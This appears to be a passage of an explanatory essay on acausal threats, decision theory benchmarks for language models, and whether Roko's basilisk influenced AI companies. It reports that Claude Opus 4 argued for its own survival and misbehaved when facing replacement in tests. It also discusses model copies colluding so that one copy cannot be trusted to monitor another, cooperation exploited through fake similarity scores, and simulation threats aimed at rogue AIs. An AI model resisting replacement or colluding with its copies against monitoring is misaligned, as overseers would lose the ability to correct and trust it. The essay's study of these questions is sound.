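This suggests that Mythos 5 leans towards FDT, although no expert had checked whether it was right about what FDT recommends. The pattern may not hold for every model. Emery Cooper, who works on the benchmark, examined 17 questions on which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, did not fully agree with EDT. Cooper thought FDT gave the same answer as EDT on 13 of them, so a preference for FDT could not explain the model's disagreement with EDT on those questions. Cooper had set aside another 16 questions because the answers might reflect something other than the model's view of decision theory. One was whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer that her new agent will behave more like a follower of CDT. Opus 4.7 said no every time, which counts as the CDT answer, but it may just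 have thought a warning was unnecessary.

One of the Mythos 5 transcripts is about evidential blackmail, in which paying is evidence that something bad has not happened but does nothing to prevent it. Mythos 5 answered that the AI should refuse to pay, and gave sound reasons. But it also recognised the problem from Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, recalled that they had argued for refusing, and said which answer it thought was expected. The transcript is good evidence that Mythos 5 can recall the literature, but much weaker evidence of what it would do if somebody tried to blackmail it.

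Nobody knows why more capable models favour these theories. They may reason better, or they may have been trained on more text from LessWrong, where one-boxing is popular. Their answers can also depend on how the question is worded. One LessWrong user found that Claude Fable took both boxes when asked in the usual way, but only one when told to ignore the consensus among philosophers.

### How they play against similar opponents

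Games are a better test of a model's behaviour than its stated opinions. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, had nine models play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. They told each model how similar the other player was to it, from 0 to 100 per cent, and collected ten decisions at each level. When they did not mention similarity, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected essentially every time.

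| Model | What it did as the similarity score rose |
|---|---|
| **DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B** | Switched abruptly from defecting to cooperating |
| **Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20** | Moved to full cooperation over several levels |
| **Qwen 3.5 27B** | Went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100% |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | Cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, then fell back to 0% |
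| **GPT 5.4 mini** | Always defected |
| **GPT-4o** | Mixed its choices at every level, cooperating slightly more as the score rose |

The six models in the first three rows reached full cooperation at scores between 60 and 80 per cent. Their written reasoning was mostly selfish. It rarely mentioned the total benefit to both players and relied instead on the idea that a similar opponent would probably make the same choice. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker it could not control, as a follower of CDT would.

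Kundu and colleagues also worked out when such reasoning should lead to cooperation. Suppose both players plan to cooperate, and one considers defecting. If the other would make the same switch with probability *b*, then under the payoffs in MIRI's example, defecting brings

*b* × 1 + (1 − *b*) × 3 = 3 − 2*b*.

Cooperating brings 2, so defecting is worse when *b* is above one half. Most of the models were a little more cautious than that.

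The models were much less careful about where the similarity score came from. When the researchers said it was based on random coin tosses or die rolls, Gemini and Claude still cooperated more as it rose. Only DeepSeek and Gemma recognised that the score was meaningless, but they still cooperated about 25 and 67 per cent of the time, respectively, when it reached 100 per cent. The models also rated one another as very similar after reading each other's reasoning, including on a difficult exam where their answers often differed. Kundu and colleagues warned that someone could exploit this by inventing a similarity score. An acausal threat also depends on the target believing that another agent's choices are linked to its own, so a model that accepts such links on poor evidence might be easier to threaten.

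Training can change both how a model plays games and what it says about decision theory. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* describes an experiment in which researchers trained Kimi K2.6 on games against copies of itself. Each copy got 1 point if both cooperated and 0 if both defected, while a lone defector got 2 and a lone cooperator lost 1. The researchers generated 16 answers to each prompt, scored each answer by how well it would do on average against the others, and reinforced those that scored above the group's average.

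This method rewards defection even though the players are copies. If a share *p* of a large group cooperates, a cooperating answer scores *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, and a defecting answer scores 2*p*. The group's average is *p*, so defectors score above average and cooperators score below it whenever the group contains both. Training therefore makes defection more common until everyone defects and scores 0.

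After 70 rounds of training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to name causal decision theory (CDT) as the correct decision theory. On the benchmark's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from evidential decision theory (EDT) to CDT and two moved the other way. Before the training, Kimi answered yes in none of 20 attempts when asked whether it is irrational to cooperate with a copy of oneself. Afterwards, it answered yes in 18 of 20. But it still never answered yes when asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same game. For comparison, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each named functional decision theory (FDT) as the correct theory in all 100 attempts.

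Companies are unlikely to train their models on exactly this game, and they may reward a team of copies for its total score, which would favour cooperation. Still, the experiment shows that developers could change a model's decision theory unintentionally, and it is not obvious which theory they should want. Anthropic noted that models inclined towards EDT might cooperate with their own copies without communicating, which would make it risky to use one copy to monitor another. A model that followed CDT would be less likely to do this, but easier for an ordinary blackmailer to exploit.

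None of these experiments threatened a model that had something to lose, so they don't show whether models that endorse refusing blackmail would refuse it. Kimi's opinions and its play moved in the same direction, which suggests that they are connected. A proper test would need to give a model a task it was trying to complete, a credible demand and a reason to believe that the blackmailer had predicted its response. It would also need an unfamiliar story, so that the model could not recall the answer from a paper.

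### Threatening an AI with simulation

Some people have proposed the reverse of the basilisk, in which humans influence a future AI by predicting it. Rolf Nelson suggested this on a mailing list in 2007, three years before Roko's post. In his example, a rogue AI is trying to finish a long calculation and could do so more reliably by taking the Earth apart to build computers. Nelson proposed that people commit in advance to having any friendly AI they built simulate rogue AIs that might have existed instead, and stop the calculation of any that attacked humanity. A real rogue AI could not tell whether it was in one of these simulations, so it might leave people alone to be safe. It would be in the same position as Dr. Evil, who had to consider that he might be the duplicate.

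A commenter in a later LessWrong discussion worked out when the threat would succeed. Let *g* be the AI's chance of finishing the calculation if it spares the Earth, *d* its chance if it destroys the Earth in the real world, and *n* the probability that it is in the real world. Destroying the Earth is the better choice only if

*d* × *n* > *g*.

If *d* is 99 per cent and *g* is 95 per cent, the AI should spare the Earth once it puts the chance of being in a simulation above about 4 per cent.

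The example works because the AI's goal is finite and a simulated calculation is as good as a real one. An AI that wants real paperclips has nothing to gain or lose inside a simulation, so it should act as if it were in the real world. The friendly AI would also need enough computing power to make convincing simulations. It couldn't simulate every possible rogue AI, though defenders replied that simulating a random sample would make each of them uncertain whether it was in a simulation. Another commenter suggested that, before looking at the outside world, a rogue AI could change itself to ignore such threats. Humans could respond by committing to punish AIs that did this, which would start another commitment race.

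People would also have the same credibility problem as Roko's AI, because once they were safe they would gain nothing by simulating rogue AIs. *Message to Any Future AI* tries to deal with part of this problem by addressing the AI directly, which an acausal threat does not do. It tells any AI reading it that the AI is probably inside a simulation with an unknown number of levels, where somebody is testing how kindly it treats humans. The AI would still have to decide whether to believe the message.

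In later proposals, humans ask less of an AI and reward it instead of punishing it. David Matolcsi argued in 2024 that humans could promise to reward simulated AIs for leaving people a small part of the universe, such as the solar system. Since an AI would give up almost nothing by doing this, even a tiny chance of being in a simulation might persuade it.

Soares had objected to similar hopes in 2022, arguing that an AI following FDT would cooperate with people only if their behaviour depended on what it would really do. People who could predict an AI that well would not need to bargain with it, because they could avoid building a dangerous one. If they could not predict it, their cooperation would not depend on its choice, and the AI would do better by defecting. Matolcsi's proposal partly avoids this objection, because the friendly AI would make the predictions after humans had succeeded.

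Soares also doubted that the worlds where humans succeed could offer enough to influence the rogue AIs in all the others. If humans succeed in one world in a thousand, they can offer each rogue AI only about a thousandth of a world's resources on average. That would still be worth far more than one solar system among billions of stars. The limit becomes a serious obstacle only if success is extremely rare, or if many other civilisations are trying to influence the same AIs.

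### A small part of the field

Anthropic's decision theory tests take up about four pages of a system card of more than 300 pages. The rest covers topics such as biological weapons, hacking, dishonesty and reckless behaviour. The tests concern how models might treat their copies, and Anthropic did not mention acausal threats as a reason for running them. Kundu and colleagues also had a practical motive, since many of the AI agents that now interact with one another run on the same few models.

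Acausal threats more clearly influenced Yudkowsky's rule about distant superintelligences, but that rule remains a proposal, as do the plans to deter AIs by simulating them. Without such threats, decision theorists would have had fewer examples to argue about. They would still have had good reasons to study prediction and commitment, because companies now run thousands of copies of the same model at once and others can test in advance how those copies will respond.

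## Have such threats influenced AI companies' decisions?

Some writers suggest that the people who fund and run AI companies act partly out of fear of a future machine, or reverence for it. The boldest example is World of Weird Things' *why peter thiel embraced roko's basilisk* (2025), about the investor Peter Thiel. Thiel had told an audience of religious technology workers that slowing down or regulating AI would hasten the arrival of the Antichrist and a totalitarian world government. The blogger wondered what disaster Thiel was really worried about, and wrote that "the only thing that comes to mind" was Roko's basilisk.

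The post contains no statement by Thiel about the basilisk, and fear of a totalitarian world government would be enough to explain the speech. The argument also can't explain why Thiel became interested in AI, since he put up $100,000 to match donations to the Singularity Institute in 2006, four years before Roko's post.

A stronger case for the claim starts with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, who did influence AI companies. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote on Twitter in 2023 that Yudkowsky had helped the London company DeepMind get funding and had been "critical in the decision to start openai". Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, knew of the basilisk by 2018. Several company leaders have said that AI could kill everyone but have kept building it, which would make sense if they thought refusing was even more dangerous for them personally. Carl Brown, in the passage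 reprinted by West Coast Stat Views, adds that people who discuss superintelligent AI in public often treat the basilisk as at least plausible.

This shows that the argument could have reached people with power over AI. Showing that it changed a decision would require something like a message from a founder telling a colleague that the company had to go ahead because a future AI would punish those who held back. Starting a company to make AI safer is not enough evidence, because Roko's AI wanted people to spend their money on reducing existential risk, and a founder could do roughly that for other reasons.

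### What OpenAI's founders wrote to one another

The best evidence about the founders' reasons comes from Musk's 2024 lawsuit against OpenAI, which accused it of betraying its original mission as a non-profit. He lost in May 2026, when the judge accepted an advisory jury's verdict and dismissed his claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. By then the two sides had released many private messages, most written long before anyone expected a trial. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects messages from 2015 to 2022.

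In the earliest email, from May 2015, Altman told Musk that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, someone other than Google should do it first. Like the basilisk, this argument treats powerful AI as inevitable and concludes that one should help to build it. But Altman's reason was an ordinary causal one, that whoever builds the technology first will affect everyone else, and it didn't depend on an AI punishing anyone.

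OpenAI's founders worried most about DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news. Two months later he said they had created OpenAI to keep any one company or person from controlling AI. In September 2017 two other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote that the goal was to avoid "an AGI dictatorship". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) The two worried that either DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, or Musk himself could become the dictator.

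One of Musk's emails comes close to the kind of evidence that would show influence, because in it he tied a decision and a sacrifice to a belief he held at the time, but the belief was about the danger of AI itself rather than an acausal threat. In November 2015, according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), he promised to give the new laboratory as much time as would be useful, even at the expense of SpaceX and Tesla. He wrote that if he really believed AI might be the biggest near-term existential threat, "action should follow belief".

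*Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports a more personal explanation that Musk gave in court. He testified that OpenAI exists because Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, called him a "specieist" in 2015, meaning someone who favours humans over future digital life. As a plaintiff recalling events from eleven years earlier, Musk is not the most reliable witness, but the emails confirm that he was worried about Google at the time. His testimony also suggests that he did not fear a vengeful AI, since he boasted under oath that he had taken the humans' side.

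Musk's handling of his donations is even harder to reconcile with that fear. In August 2017, during an argument over who would control OpenAI, he approved his money manager's decision to hold back his usual quarterly donation of $5 million. A month later he told the other founders that he would stop funding them until they committed to staying. Roko's AI was supposed to punish donors who knew about the danger and gave less than they could. A donor who believed this would have been taking an enormous personal risk by withholding money in a dispute over board seats. Musk might have thought that Tesla's AI work would count in his favour instead, but none of his messages suggests this.

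OpenAI's 2018 charter promises that if a "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. The stated reason is that a late race could leave no time for safety precautions. People who wanted to placate a future AI would also want to help the project that was about to succeed, but they would have to help it even if it didn't meet those two conditions.

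None of the collected messages mentions the basilisk or any other punishment by a future AI. Some passages are redacted, though, and one reader of the collection suggested that powerful people have their most sensitive conversations by phone. That reader also doubted that the founders ever discussed their reasons at length. Another reader disagreed, saying that Musk and Altman had both read *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's 2014 book about the dangers of advanced AI, and had met Bostrom in 2015. If so, they knew the literature on AI risk well enough to have come across stranger ideas, but they wrote about the familiar risks.

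### A private journal and a ban on extinction

A diary is a good place to look for motives that people would be embarrassed to admit. Brockman had kept one since 2010. He testified that it was deeply personal and "never meant for the world to see" (Lopatto and Lawler, 2026), but Musk's lawyers read parts of it to the jury. In the most damaging entry, from 2017, Brockman had written, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" According to the Miami Herald, he disputed the lawyers' interpretation and said the founders had by then recognised that they needed a for-profit company to support the mission.

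In another entry, quoted in Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*, Brockman asked whether the founders wanted to be "the people who bring elon to control of the AGI", but added that Musk was famous and smart and had resources. These entries show Brockman privately weighing money and power. But Musk's lawyers were trying to prove greed, so they had no reason to look for entries about decision theory, and the public has not seen the whole journal.

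The testimony is less informative than the documents, partly because the judge restricted it. After Musk told the jury that the biggest risk was AI killing everyone, the judge told the lawyers that "issues of extinction are excluded", according to The Information. A witness who had joined OpenAI because of a frightening argument about superintelligence would have had little chance to explain it. Much of the testimony was instead about control. In Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*, Altman recalls the founders asking Musk what would happen to his control of the company when he died. Musk apparently replied that he might pass it to his children.

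### Calls to slow down

In the popular version of the basilisk, the AI punishes people who delay its creation. Anyone who believed that would be reluctant to call for a slowdown, so the 2026 debate about the pace of AI development is a useful test of whether the threat has influenced AI companies.

In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. In his announcement, he accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (reprinted in Osterhout 2026, *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity*). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI would cause human extinction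 within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies and countries to cooperate in pacing AI (Franzen 2026, *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*).

Altman and Musk supported the call. By November, Amodei had proposed that governments be able to block risky training, and that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Altman and Brockman had proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web, they said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

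These people gave extinction, reckless competition and loss of control as their reasons. Under the popular version of the basilisk, a promise to do without superintelligence would be about the most dangerous thing a developer could publish, so making one is evidence that the threat did not influence the developer. The evidence is weaker for Roko's original version, in which the AI cared about existential risk and might have approved of a careful delay. Making a proposal is also much easier than pausing, and the companies have continued to release stronger models.

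The day after Coxon resigned, Burneko argued in Defector that the alarmists inside AI companies overwhelmingly did not want to slow AI down. The July letter had already given some reason to doubt this, and Amodei's essay soon gave more. Burneko's observation that most of the people who issue these warnings stay in their jobs was better supported. That needs explaining, but the explanations he offered, such as marketing and the pleasure of feeling that one's work decides the fate of humanity, have nothing to do with punishment.

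Other critics suspected self-interest. In *The Other AIs*, Houser (2026) argued that talk of unprecedented danger inspires awe that attracts funding. In *The men building AI want us to fear it*, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) thought Amodei, Altman and Musk might have had selfish reasons for supporting a slowdown, but warned against dismissing the danger for that reason. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) replied that company leaders had given the same warnings before they had companies. Altman, for instance, wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

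Alexander's point is good evidence that the fear of extinction is sincere, at least for the leaders whose warnings came first. But extinction would kill people whether or not they helped build the AI, so fearing it gives nobody a selfish reason to help.

### Staying on a machine's good side

Some people in the industry have talked or acted as though an AI might one day hold their behaviour against them. Their reasons can be very different, even when they say or do similar things.

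| Reason for being considerate to an AI | What the person has in mind |
|---|---|
| **Joke** | Other people will find it funny |
| **Ordinary prudence** | The AI may remember how people treated it, or read about it later, and respond accordingly |
| **Concern for AI welfare** | The AI may have experiences or preferences that matter morally |
| **Acausal threat** | The AI would punish people because a policy of punishment gives those who predict it a reason to help |

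One can distinguish prudence from giving in to an acausal threat by asking whether the AI would have a reason to treat people differently even if nobody had predicted that it would. For example, an employee who is rude to a junior colleague may regret it when the colleague becomes the boss. The new boss could resent the rudeness or doubt the employee's loyalty without relying on any special decision theory.

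The most suggestive case is Way of the Future, a church founded to promote the worship of a "Godhead" based on AI. Its founder, Anthony Levandowski, is an engineer who worked on self-driving cars at Google and Uber. The church wrote on its website in 2017 that it might be important for machines to see "who is friendly to their cause and who is not". It planned to keep track of who had helped and for how long, which an AI like Roko's could use to decide whom to punish.

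But Levandowski's hopes for the list are consistent with ordinary prudence. He told Wired that he wanted a superintelligent AI to see humans as its beloved elders. He also compared humanity's choice to one between being a pet and being livestock, and said that people do not look after an animal that bites them. An AI could favour people with a friendly record because they were likely to stay friendly, just as a new government may trust those who supported it before it took power. This reason would apply even if nobody had predicted the AI.

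Levandowski's engineering also had very little to do with the church. He had entered a self-driving motorcycle in a robot race in 2004, six years before Roko's post. He closed the church at the end of 2020 and gave its remaining funds, about $175,000, to a civil rights charity. If he had feared punishment by a future AI, he would probably have used the money differently. He did, however, announce a revival of the church in 2023.

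Altman's best-known remark of this kind is a joke. In April 2025 a Twitter user wondered how much OpenAI had spent on electricity because people say "please" and "thank you" to its models. Altman answered, "tens of millions of dollars well spent--you never know". The last three words play on the familiar idea that a machine might remember who treated it well. If he half meant them, he was expressing ordinary prudence, and OpenAI does not appear to have decided anything differently as a result. Musk's "Rococo" pun, reported by The Conversation, is even weaker evidence that such threats influenced company decisions.

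Anthropic has made a decision about its old models and given its reasons in writing. In November 2025, it promised to keep the weights of every model it had publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, so keeping them makes it possible to run the model again. Anthropic also promised to interview models before retiring them and to record any preferences they had about the development of future models.

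Anthropic gave four reasons. Some users value a particular model, and researchers can still learn from old ones. Models might also have morally relevant preferences or experiences, a reason that applies even to a model that could never harm anybody. The fourth reason was safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its own survival when it faced replacement, and it sometimes misbehaved when it had no acceptable way to prevent being replaced. The company hoped that treating retired models more gently would give later ones less reason to misbehave.

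The safety reason involves ordinary cause and effect, although it resembles a response to a threat. The models exist, Anthropic can observe what they do, and it can train later models on text that describes how it treated earlier ones. Anthropic's position is closer to that of an employer improving its reputation than to that of a person guessing what a distant mind wants. Storing weights is also cheap compared with training models, so Anthropic would not have needed a very strong reason to do it.

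### Money, rivalry, curiosity and hope

There is much more evidence for the other explanations of why people build AI. Money mattered to many of OpenAI's early recruits. When Altman heard in December 2015 that DeepMind was about to make them large counteroffers, he proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. In 2018 Brockman told Musk that when OpenAI lost people, it was almost always over pay. Brockman and Sutskever had already admitted to their co-founders that they had let the prospect of financial returns influence their decisions about control of the company.

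Curiosity also motivates some AI developers. According to The Information, Sebastian Mallaby's book about Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine*, presents DeepMind as originally a way for him to pursue his passion for understanding intelligence. In 2015 Bostrom asked Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks then at Google, why he continued research that he expected governments to misuse. Hinton replied that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". Musk gave a similar reason when his company xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, saying he had somewhat reconciled himself to the possibility that AI would turn out badly because he would at least like to be alive to see it happen.

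Many developers also believe that safety-minded people should build AI first. Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how its Claude models should behave, calls the company's position a "calculated bet". Anthropic argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers who care about safety should be at the frontier. Altman's first email to Musk made nearly the same argument about Google. This belief can sustain a race that none of the competitors wants, because each has a reason to build as long as it expects the others to. Of these explanations, this belief is the closest to the basilisk, because it can lead people to help create a technology they fear, though it involves no punishment.

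Hendrycks (2026) offers a more unusual explanation in *Suicidal Compassion*. He argues that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a cosmos filled with blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to achieve it. Roko also worried about utilitarian reasoning that would sacrifice people for a greater good, but he attributed it to the AI rather than to its developers. If Hendrycks is right, hope motivates these developers. Hope also drives the ambitions that Adam Becker, a critic of the industry, describes in the Michael Dukakis Institute's *Tech billionaires are making a risky bet with humanity's future*. These include building a superintelligence that solves the world's most pressing problems and merging with it to achieve something like immortality.

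Becker's account would also explain the reverence that World of Weird Things reported among technology billionaires. Someone who thinks AI could make them immortal has an ordinary reason to fund it, and may well describe it in religious terms. Their funding and language therefore aren't evidence that they expect to suffer if they don't help build it.

A person can have several of these motives at once, and fear of the basilisk could in principle be another. But comparing companies suggests that a secret fear of it would explain little that the other motives don't. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, called Musk's warnings about AI "hysterical" in 2016, and he has since spent enormous sums on building it. He dismisses the danger and Musk dreads it, yet both seem to be building AI as fast as they can.

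### How much the silence proves

A sceptic could answer that people influenced by the basilisk would never admit it. The argument was already a popular joke by the time OpenAI's founders began writing to one another in 2015, and an executive who admitted believing it would have looked ridiculous to investors.

How much the silence counts depends on how likely such a person would have been to leave a trace. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 10 per cent chance that the basilisk influenced a decision by one of OpenAI's founders. Let *m* be the probability that, if it did, the published messages would mention it. Since they do not, the chance becomes

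0.1(1 − *m*) / (1 − 0.1*m*).

The chance falls to about 1 per cent if *m* is 90 per cent, and to about 5 per cent if *m* is 50 per cent. If *m* is only 10 per cent, the chance barely changes, falling to about 9 per cent. The starting figure is only illustrative, and a lower one would be easier to defend, given how few people in the 2016 LessWrong survey called the argument correct.

The emails probably have a fairly high *m*. In them, the founders admitted to greed, stress and distrust of one another, and Brockman and Sutskever even said that fear had kept them from raising their concerns sooner. The founders were also trying to persuade one another to give up time and money, so anyone who found the basilisk convincing had a motive to mention it. The testimony has a much lower *m* because of the judge's ruling on extinction.

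The argument also gives believers a reason to keep quiet, since they would think that telling a colleague about it put that colleague in danger. They would still have to explain their decisions, and would probably give respectable reasons such as safety or competition. Their emails could then look the same as those of people who really held those reasons.

For this reason, actions that someone afraid of the basilisk would have been unlikely to take are better evidence than silence. Examples include Musk's suspension of his donations and Altman and Brockman's promise to forgo superintelligence if the alternative is losing human control. Both concern OpenAI, whose private records the lawsuit opened. The lawsuit revealed far less about how decisions were made at Anthropic, at Google DeepMind or in China's AI companies, where outsiders still depend mostly on the reasons people choose to give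 in public.
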